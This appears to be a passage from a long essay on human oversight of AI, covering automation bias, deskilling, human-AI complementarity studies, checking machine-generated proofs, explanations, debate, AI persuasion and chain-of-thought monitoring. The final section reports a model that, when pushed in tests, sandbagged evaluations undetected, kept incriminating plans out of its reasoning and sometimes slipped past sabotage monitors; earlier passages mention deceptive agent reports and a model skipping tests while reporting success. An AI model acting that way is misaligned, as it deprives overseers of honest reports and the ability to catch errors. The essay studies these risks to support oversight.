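Understanding the limits wouldn't be enough. A language model can explain what it means to stay within one's authority, and can probably recognise a breach in somebody else's work. Whether it stops at the limit itself depends on what its training rewarded, and training that rewards finished tasks may pull the other way. Klein and colleagues treated the compact as an agreement that each party keeps up through its conduct, and users need evidence of that conduct before they can rely on it. (Whether people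 should be able to stop such an agent regardless is a separate question, which comes up later.)

### Is teamwork with a weaker partner worth the cost?

Johnson and Vera support their claim that more capable machines need more teaming ability mainly with examples. Advanced airliners typically require longer pilot training than their predecessors. The original Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, bumped around the room at random, while a later model maps the room as it cleans. The map came with an app that shows owners what the robot has cleaned and lets them schedule its work. Johnson and Vera see a general pattern in which designers aim for full automation and end up with collaboration.

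They reject the view that people are the part of the system that limits its speed, safety and cost, and should therefore be replaced. On that view, coordination would take effort and bring little benefit when the machine is much better than its partner.

The experiments support this view more strongly than Johnson and Vera do. In the cooking simulations, even an agent trained with an exact copy of its human-like partner generally scored lower with that partner than two self-play agents scored together, because the partner's mistakes limited what any teammate could achieve. In tag-team chess, the value of being a good partner depended on the coin toss, which kept the weak player involved. A team that could choose would let Leela make every move, and Leela would then score 86% of the points against the more cooperative program, as in ordinary chess.

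One of Johnson and Vera's examples is also outdated. They compared Tesla, which kept the driver involved and had sold cars for years, with Waymo, which had designed its cars to work without a driver and still had no commercial product. Waymo has since carried paying passengers in cars with no one driving.

A Roomba's owner doesn't help with the cleaning. The Roomba has an app because the owner lives in the house and cares when the noise starts and which rooms are done. Waymo's passengers don't help with the driving either, but they still have to tell the car where to go. However skilled these machines become, people still depend on them for a result, and the machines still depend on people to decide what that result should be.

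Johnson and Vera's claim is therefore too broad. Handovers, shared plans and moves that a weaker partner can follow are worth the effort while that partner has part of the task to do, but they add needless work when the machine can do it all. Asking permission and reporting accurately become more important as people hand over larger jobs, because a misunderstanding can then spoil more work or do more harm. They still lead to interruptions and unfinished tasks, and OpenAI's trouble in balancing persistence against scope is partly a matter of how many of them users will accept.

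## Does keeping people engaged keep them able to catch errors?

Having a machine ask a person's permission doesn't protect anyone if that person can't tell a good request from a bad one. This is partly why cognitive systems engineers want people to stay engaged in the work. That principle contains two claims that need different evidence.

There are two separate claims about how engagement helps people catch errors. The first is that somebody who takes part in the work will notice when the machine goes wrong. The second is that somebody who keeps doing the work over the years will keep the skill to judge it. A person can have that skill without having followed events, as when a veteran comes in from home during an emergency. A new recruit may follow every step but have no idea which of them is odd.

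### Out of the loop

An operator is out of the loop when the automation perceives, decides and acts without them. If the automation then fails, the operator is poorly prepared to take over. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

One problem is that skills fade with disuse. Operators also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. They may grow complacent about a machine that rarely fails, or lose the feedback they got from doing the job by hand. They also take in information more passively, like a passenger who sees the same streets as the driver but couldn't find the way back.

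Passivity seems to matter a good deal to how well people handle automation failures. When researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail, poor situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over what the system did lost less awareness. The researchers thought the shift from active to passive thinking was the most likely cause of the loss.

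Across eighteen experiments that compared lighter and heavier automation of the same task, heavier automation usually improved results while it worked. When it broke down completely, it tended to leave people worse at resuming the task by hand. Engineers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

A rank correlation gives a rough idea of how consistently performance changed as automation increased. It would be +1 if performance rose with every increase and −1 if it always fell. The average was +0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 after a breakdown, though only nine of the experiments tested a breakdown.

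The trade-off was sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of them seem to have measured it. People who receive only an analysis still have to make the decision, so they have to look at what it depends on. Pilots who sketched their own routes in the flight-planning study by Layton and colleagues likewise looked more closely at the storms.

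*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a proposed way to keep operators involved. However, the eighteen experiments don't point to a safe middle level. Each increase in automation seems to improve routine work but make recovery somewhat worse.

This is decent support for the first claim, but most of the participants were students doing fairly artificial tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such experiments to predict how people will perform in reasonably complex systems. They believe complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather develop design principles by studying work in complex settings.

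A complete breakdown is also an easy case in one respect, because people find out about it. A machine may look exactly the same when it gives a wrong answer as when it gives a right one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own correct judgement or other evidence. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on bad advice when they had good reason to reject it.

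*Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that some doctors may defer to an AI tool even when their own judgement is more accurate. Others may distrust the tool after seeing it misclassify a growth or raise too many alerts.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal much about this bias. If a machine is right nine times out of ten, somebody who accepts everything it suggests will also be right nine times out of ten, and will look like a good judge of its advice. To see whether people are using their judgement, a researcher has to look at the cases the machine gets wrong and know what similar people would have answered without its help.

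### What people catch on their own

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on tasks that resemble overseeing AI systems. They assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task as unsafe. Others tested reasoning or knowledge of facts and cultures, or asked which of two replies a user had preferred.

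At least three people answered each question, and Shi and colleagues treated the most common answer as the human answer. They compared these answers with those of two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

They define two quantities:

- **Opportunity** is the share of all questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong. Choosing the human answer here would correct an error.
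- **Risk** is the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right. Choosing the human answer here would introduce an error.

People working without help scored 62.5%, and Sonnet scored 65.3%. Their results combine as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

A referee who always chose the right answer when either side had it would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Gemini's figures are similar, with an opportunity of 13.2%, a risk of 14.2% and a best possible score of 76.6%.

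People made many of the same mistakes as Sonnet even without seeing its answers, presumably because some questions are hard for everyone. If their errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions instead of 22%, and the opportunity would have been nearly 22%.

People were still a better source of corrections than a second AI model. Sonnet's errors resembled Gemini's more than either model's errors resembled people's. If the correct answer were chosen whenever either source gave it, the two models together would have scored 74.9% on the test questions, compared with 78% or 79% for one model and the people. In seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

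The household robot tasks show how useful it could be to keep people able to catch errors. When the tasks spelled out the objects and actions involved, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet did better on the safe tasks. It correctly accepted 15 that people refused, and people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused.

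The pattern was different when an AI agent in a simulated trading job received inside information and then reported to its manager. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, and the reverse happened twice. But Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people missed. A single accuracy score would hide these differences, and an overseer who cares more about missed deception than false alarms might prefer Sonnet for this task.

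Two features of the study limit how far these figures apply to stronger machines. Sonnet was less than three percentage points ahead of the people, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for AI, leaving out datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more. The opportunity would probably be smaller in work that the AI does well.

### What happened when people had help

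Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance, each meant to keep people involved in the decision.

In the first, Sonnet offered up to three answers, each with a short reason, and the person chose. To discourage people from simply following the AI, the researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence in each.

In the second, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the person could edit, and left the others blank. Then it either divided the unresolved parts further or put together a final answer for the person to review.

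| | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Divided question (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% without help, 61.7% with it | 62.5% without help, 64.5% with it |
| Questions the AI got right | 7.3 points higher with help | 11.5 points higher with help |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36.7% without help, 20.6% with it | 36.2% without help, 21.8% with it |

Overall scores barely changed, but people's errors became much more like the AI's. With three answers to choose from, people lost about 220 correct answers on questions Sonnet got wrong and gained about 190 on questions it got right. With the divided questions, they lost about 210 and gained about 290, so the total alone would make the help look like an improvement.

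For oversight, the corrections matter more than the total, because an organisation that already has the AI's answer gains from a person only when they disagree with a wrong answer. People given three answers did this so much less often that the perfect referee's score would fall from 78.0% to about 72%.

In the robot tasks, people working without help gave the right answer on unsafe detailed plans 89.7% of the time. This fell to 81.2% with three answers and 84.9% with divided questions, although people did get better at accepting safe plans.

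Offering alternatives did little to prevent the problem. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list found the right answer only 11% of the time in the deception dataset and 16% of the time in the preferred-replies dataset. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top choice, so they probably went wrong because the reasons it gave for that answer were more convincing.

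In one example of this, a trading agent bought shares after repeated tips and mentioned the tips in its report to the manager. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive, and all three people who worked without help agreed. Three others saw Sonnet's reasons for both answers, and all three said the report was deceptive. They were less confident than the first group, so they apparently had doubts but followed the AI anyway.

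Dividing the question could also keep people busy while leading them toward one answer. In one example, people chose between two replies to someone worried about streaming's effect on art. Gemini generated the question of which reply showed more detailed and empathetic validation, gave B as the answer, and then rated B better overall. All three people given this help chose B, taking between 57 and 347 seconds. People without help took 27 to 80 seconds and all chose A, which the original user had preferred.

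Gemini was supposed to leave the parts it was unsure of to the person. But on the questions about culture, it filled in 96% of the parts itself and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed the work they were meant to share.

### How far to trust the comparison

The comparisons between people with and without help are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups in separate studies between July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that people were assigned to groups at random. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people judging the robot tasks without help. The groups may therefore have differed in ability or effort, and the study can't show exactly how much of the change the assistance caused.

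The advice people saw also sometimes differed from the answer the AI gave when working alone. For two of the datasets, the AI could search the web when answering by itself but not when assisting a person. On one of them, a set of factual questions, Sonnet's help lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, though it might have done less damage if it could have searched the web.

The effects also varied a great deal by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, which people answered poorly without help. So these results don't show that assistance generally makes people worse.

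At first, the software threw away about a quarter of the unassisted answers to the culture questions because people had typed them in the wrong format. This mistake accounted for most of the apparent benefit of dividing those questions. Shi and colleagues found and fixed it, but the fact that a small technical choice had such a large effect is a good reason to want a replication.

Even so, the correction rate fell by about 15 percentage points with both kinds of help and both AI models, while accuracy rose on questions the AI got right. Automation bias explains this pattern better than a difference in ability does, because less able people would normally do worse whether the AI was right or wrong.

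### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people follow the machine because they see its answer first, one obvious remedy is to make them answer before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call devices of this kind "cognitive forcing functions", and report in *To Trust or to Think* that they can reduce overreliance on AI. Shi and colleagues name the approach as a promising one for oversight but did not test it. (They also suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, which the next section takes up.)

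People who answer before seeing the machine's advice have something to compare it with. Answering first also leaves a record of their original judgment, so if they change their mind, a supervisor can see that and check whether they were right to.

The remedy can lower accuracy when the machine is usually right, because people who stick to their own answers are wrong in most disagreements and right in only a few. This may be why clinicians in the medical studies tended to gain less when they made up their own minds first. A hospital that wants the best average accuracy may prefer clinicians to defer, but if it wants to know when the machine is failing, it needs their first opinions, including the many that are wrong.

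Somebody still has to choose between the human and AI answers, and this proved harder than collecting good answers. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing, mostly based on how confident each side was, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even the rule that turned out best for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than using whichever side was more accurate.

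The AI's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Shi and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model the same question five times and checking how often its answers agreed. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule broke ties in the AI's favour, so it discarded 39 correct human refusals.

The same weakness showed up across the datasets on safety and deception. There, a confidence rule and two versions of a rule based on the question's content all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with only 3% or 4% in the other datasets. Forced thinking can therefore preserve a correct human answer without doing any good, because nobody acts on it.

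It also cannot stop people from abandoning a correct first answer when they read a persuasive argument against it. The people who judged the trading report seem to have had doubts but gave way anyway. An organisation that wants independent answers probably has to keep the first answer and send disagreements to somebody else, at least when a mistake would be serious.

### Does skill survive years of help?

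The second claim is that staying engaged preserves the skill to judge. Colonoscopy offers some of the best evidence, because hospitals count what doctors find. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel through a camera on a flexible tube, and an AI tool can mark possible growths on the screen as they appear. The usual measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancer.

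Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a tool. They looked only at examinations done without it, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

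The decline remained when the researchers took other factors into account, including the patients' age and sex. They concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the reason.

The doctors and patients were not assigned at random, so other changes between the two periods could explain some or all of the fall. For instance, the patients examined without AI after the tool arrived may have differed from those examined before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution about blaming AI alone. If AI did contribute, it is also unclear how. The doctors may have forgotten how to recognise a growth, or they may just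 have become less attentive when working without the tool, which would be easier to reverse.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a slightly different measure from the Polish study's.

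| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the tool. After it was taken away, they did about as well as they had before getting it, adjusting for differences between patients. So they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the tool. The experienced doctors showed no reliable change at any stage.

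These results weaken the case for deskilling without ruling it out. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order over many months, so ordinary practice could have improved the less experienced ones and hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

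The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have kept their skill because the tool didn't help them find more, so they had little reason to rely on it. If so, the trial is weaker evidence of what happens when people come to depend on a machine that is much better than they are.

Go players improved after programs appeared that could beat any of them, which suggests that a superhuman machine can even make people more skilled. Players can study a program's moves between games, but in an ordinary game they have to choose every move themselves, so their games regularly test what they have learned. A player who let the program choose would make stronger moves but would no longer be tested in this way.

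The hospitals offered nothing quite like this. The Norwegian doctors worked without the tool in the first and last phases, but when they had it, it stayed on throughout the inspection. They could see what it marked, but the marks didn't reveal growths that both they and the tool had missed.

### Being present or thinking independently

If the Polish result is right, it counts against a simple version of the engagement principle. The doctors were about as engaged as anybody can be. They steered the instrument through every examination and decided what to remove, and the tool took over only part of the looking. If their skill declined anyway, staying at the controls wasn't enough to preserve their skill at the part the machine did for them.

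Keeping people busy does not ensure that they notice errors. The people who answered Gemini's divided questions had plenty to do, but they made fewer corrections than people who never saw the AI's work. Shi and colleagues found that spending much more time on a task did not consistently make people more accurate. Several of the pilots who received the computer's bad route to San Antonio chose it despite working hard.

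Unlike the others, the people who caught the most errors had formed an opinion without the machine's. This suggests a more specific form of the principle. A person who is supposed to catch errors should reach a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, or on some cases never see it. A person who is supposed to keep a skill needs to practise that skill without help, and then find out how well they did.

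Organisations need to do this for only some decisions. A hospital could have doctors read a random sample of scans alone, while the machine reads the same scans separately. This would give the doctors practice and show how often they catch the machine's mistakes, which the hospital can't learn from records in which every doctor saw the machine's opinion first. Shi and colleagues could measure the lost corrections only because they had a group that worked without help.

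Such a sample takes time, and patients whose doctor works alone must not receive worse care because of it. Most of that risk would be removed if the machine read the same scans and another person settled disagreements. This is harder to arrange in an aircraft or a control room, because two people deciding independently can't both carry out their decisions. Simulators are better suited to practice in those settings.

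Independent answers are of little use, though, if the people giving them are often wrong. People working alone were wrong on 63% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Their answers were still useful because Sonnet made so many mistakes. A much better AI might err on only 5% of the questions. If people stayed as accurate as before, both on the questions the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong, they could correct it on 1.8% of all questions but would be wrong on about 22.5% where it was right, or about twelve false alarms for every correction.

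The real ratio could easily be worse, since the few errors left would probably be harder for people to spot. This illustrates Bainbridge's objection that people whose judgement falls short of the machine's have a weak basis for checking it. A reviewer who faces twelve false alarms for each real error needs more than another unaided opinion of the same quality to tell them apart.

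## Can people check the work of a machine that knows more than they do?

A reviewer who is worse at a job than the machine can still check its work if checking takes less skill than doing the job. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but most people take much longer to find those two factors from the product. How much people gain from observability therefore depends partly on the kind of work.

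Observability also covers three abilities, and people often have some without the others when the machine knows more than they do. The first is seeing what the machine did, such as which files it opened or which controls it moved. The second is understanding its reasons. The third is verifying its result, which is sometimes possible without knowing what it did or why. The pilots whose software silently deleted the altitude limits mainly had trouble seeing what it did, because any pilot who notices a missing limit understands that it matters. With a stronger machine, people usually lose the ability to understand its reasons before they lose the other two.

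### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it, because the checker follows one line of reasoning and doesn't have to search through the many that fail. The advantage is greatest when the answer comes with a simple test.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. They take the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more, and offer a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². A reader who could never have found a factorisation can still put in x = 0. The original gives 1 and the supposed factorisation gives −1, so the proof is wrong. Any number except 1 and −1 would have exposed the mistake. (The claim itself is true, because the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).)

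Long arguments lose much of this advantage. One bad step can ruin a 166-page proof, so the reader has to check every step, with no indication of where a simple substitution would help. In February 2026 an OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review".

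Other claims are hard to check because they concern things the machine didn't show. A pilot can add up the fuel for a proposed route and confirm that it is within the limit. But to confirm that no cheaper route exists, the pilot would have to search the alternatives, which was the computer's job. A treatment plan is hard to check because its results may take months to appear and nobody sees what another plan would have done. And when people disagree about goals, as the pilots did over fuel and safety near Dallas, there is no right answer to test against.

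### Seven hundred manuscripts

People have gone further in mathematics than in any other field to make a strong machine's work checkable. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation that gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

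About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with catching the mistake.

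Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results with no Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and only one had a formal check, Infobae reports.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. One reason is that the number of attempts affects how far to trust the successes. Even if a model rarely produces a convincing but wrong proof, reviewers can receive a good many of them when it attempts thousands of problems. As an invented example, suppose a model tries 4,000 problems, solves 350, and produces such a proof for 1% of the rest. It would deliver about 387 solutions, and nearly one in ten would be wrong.

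### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and results that it has already checked. The length of the proof and the skill or honesty of its author make no difference. A person who understands none of the argument can run the checker and learn whether the formal theorem follows. The person does need to confirm that the code adds no axioms and never uses "sorry", a keyword that tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

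Somebody must also read the theorem to check that it states what was intended. The statement "every bridge on this list can carry 40 tonnes" is true if the list is empty, and a checker would be right to accept it. A formal statement can go wrong in the same way if it uses too narrow a definition or includes an unintended assumption.

Checking a theorem's assumptions is a much smaller job than reading its proof. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that sets each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the original paper, and marks any that the paper leaves implicit. One paper produced about 26,000 lines of Lean, but its author could confirm the theorem assumption by assumption without reading the proofs. In another paper by the same team, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that the team could not repair. The authors were checking their own theorems,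 though, and someone unfamiliar with the subject would find it harder to judge whether an assumption belonged there.

A formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, to translate the faulty factorisation above into Lean. It instead produced a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that the check had passed could easily have believed the original argument was sound.

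They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result. In September the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. One step in the paper bounds a solution's derivatives (its rates of change) using four further derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker bound. At another step, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

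This is probably not fatal, since Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who borrows a step from the paper can't rely on the Lean check for it. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can reliably resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, though this worst-case result doesn't prevent a careful reader from working out what a particular theorem means.

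Checking the machine's work has so far given people little understanding of it. Mathematicians who believe the Navier–Stokes proof said they could learn hardly anything from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that OpenAI's formal proofs are also awkward to read. Proving a repeated piece once and reusing it can shorten a proof. Aryal found that the proofs in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects achieved 31% of the shortening possible this way, compared with 73% in Lean's main library, which people wrote. The gap was narrower for proofs that called no automated tools, at 55% against 86%. These figures measure size, and a short proof can be just as hard to follow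 as a long one.

People also can't tell from a correct result how the machine got it, so they need a record of what it did. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. The Lean code would look the same whether or not the allegation was true. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland told Scientific American people should treat claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate them.

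### Explanations that raise agreement

Most work has no proof checker, so designers have often had the machine explain its work instead. They hope that people will accept the work when the explanation is good and doubt it when the explanation is bad.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in the evidence for this. In the earlier studies they reviewed, explanations had made people more accurate, but the machine was much better than the people and would have done better alone than the two did together.

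As with the clinicians, such a gain may only reflect people deferring to the machine more often. Suppose the machine answers 87 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A person who accepts 60% of its answers, whether right or wrong, will get about 57 questions right. If an explanation only makes them accept 80% of its answers, still whether right or wrong, their score rises to about 72, but they reject about three of the machine's errors instead of about five.

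Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the machine was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. In every condition, teams were more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. But explaining the machine's answers did not improve team accuracy significantly more than just showing its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the machine's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

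Bansal and colleagues tried to correct this by also explaining the second-best answer when the machine was unsure. This didn't significantly improve the results. In a pilot with beer reviews, arguing for both answers made people less likely to follow bad advice, but worked less well overall than explaining only the machine's choice.

The people in these studies knew as much about the task as the machine did, and they still couldn't use its explanations to tell good answers from bad. A less knowledgeable person would have even less to go on. (Explanations may still help somebody learn the job or take it over, which these experiments didn't test.)

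### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried leaving out parts of an AI fact-checker's explanation. People had to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual people working without help were right 75.1% of the time.

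The fact-checker was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It got only 60.5% of them right, while a majority vote of unassisted people got 71.3%. Jain and colleagues gave people these sentences and varied how much of the AI's work was shown with them.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
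| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

The AI's verdict and reasoning helped people most when they were right and did the most harm when they were wrong. The quotations alone also helped when the AI was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When people used the quotations to decide the uncertain sentences and the AI decided the rest, accuracy over the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

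The software made sure that every quotation offered as evidence appeared on the cited web page, so people could trust the words even if they distrusted the machine. But the machine still chose which pages to quote. Through unintended bias or deliberate deception, it could leave out the one page with contrary evidence without misquoting anyone.

It's less clear that this method would still work if the machine knew much more than the person. The raters were already better than the AI on the sentences they judged. In a later round, when they had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse.

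Participants in Shi and colleagues' study corrected fewer errors when the AI helped, but the study didn't test the effect of evidence on its own. There may also be little to gain from human checking in other work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining human and AI judgements improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

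### Two machines and a judge

Debate is a more ambitious idea, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, since the attacker needs to find only one flaw.

The faulty factorisation shows how this could work. A reader facing a long proof doesn't know where to look, but an opponent who says "try x = 0 on this line" makes the check easy. Similarly, when Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that one part of the Navier–Stokes paper worried them, it took less than four minutes to point to the lines of code that needed a fifth derivative. A mathematician could then check those lines and decide. Because the researchers had told Astra where to search, this didn't test whether it would have found the mismatch by itself.

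The idea works only if the argument eventually reaches a claim the judge can check. If recognising the flaw takes as much knowledge as writing the proof, the judge can't assess either the proof or the objection to it.

Results so far are mixed. Jain and colleagues summarise experiments published in 2022 and 2023 as showing that debate helps only under "knowledge asymmetry", for example when the debaters have read something that the judge has not. That is encouraging, because the difficulty in checking a stronger machine is that it knows more than the person judging it. They also mention CriticGPT, an AI critic from 2024, which outperformed individual people, but teams of a human and the AI did no better than the AI alone.

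Jain and colleagues' own experiment included a brief form of debate. Participants saw two complete analyses of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This didn't lead them to follow the AI's mistakes, but it also didn't help them when the AI was right, and they did significantly worse than people who saw only the evidence. Jain and colleagues suspect that participants may just have ignored the arguments.

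This was a weak test of debate, because neither side could reply to the other and point out a bad step in its argument. The people were also more accurate than the AI on these sentences, so the judge was not the less informed party. The result is evidence against just showing people two opposing essays, but it is much weaker evidence about a debate with several rounds in which each side has to answer the other's best point.

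### When the machine is the better arguer

Any method that relies on a human judge must account for how persuasive AI systems have become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

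The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it a further 4.6 points. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

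Coaching debaters against the AI narrowed their disadvantage but didn't remove it. In the first experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage most likely came from being able to produce far more information than a person can.

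A judge can't check that much information as it arrives. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4). A person overseeing a stronger machine is likely to be in that position.

These conversations were about policy questions with no correct answer, so they don't show that AI can argue for a falsehood as well as for the truth. They also had no opponent arguing the other side, and in a debate between equally strong systems, the two sides' persuasive power might cancel out. But the experiments give designers a reason to limit how much either side can say, because a short case with one checkable point suits a weaker judge better than a thorough case does.

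### Reading the machine's reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misconduct. This form of observability requires little expertise. Someone who can't follow advanced code can still understand a line in which the model plans to skip a test and report that it passed.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on the model putting its plans into words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

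OpenAI adds that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that it has seen no evidence of secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The fall in flags is hard to interpret because monitorability also fell. A model will receive fewer flags if it misbehaves less or if its misbehaviour is harder to see. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, we can't tell from the count which of these happened.

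The weakness did not surprise OpenAI's researchers. Gizmodo notes that several of them had co-written a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

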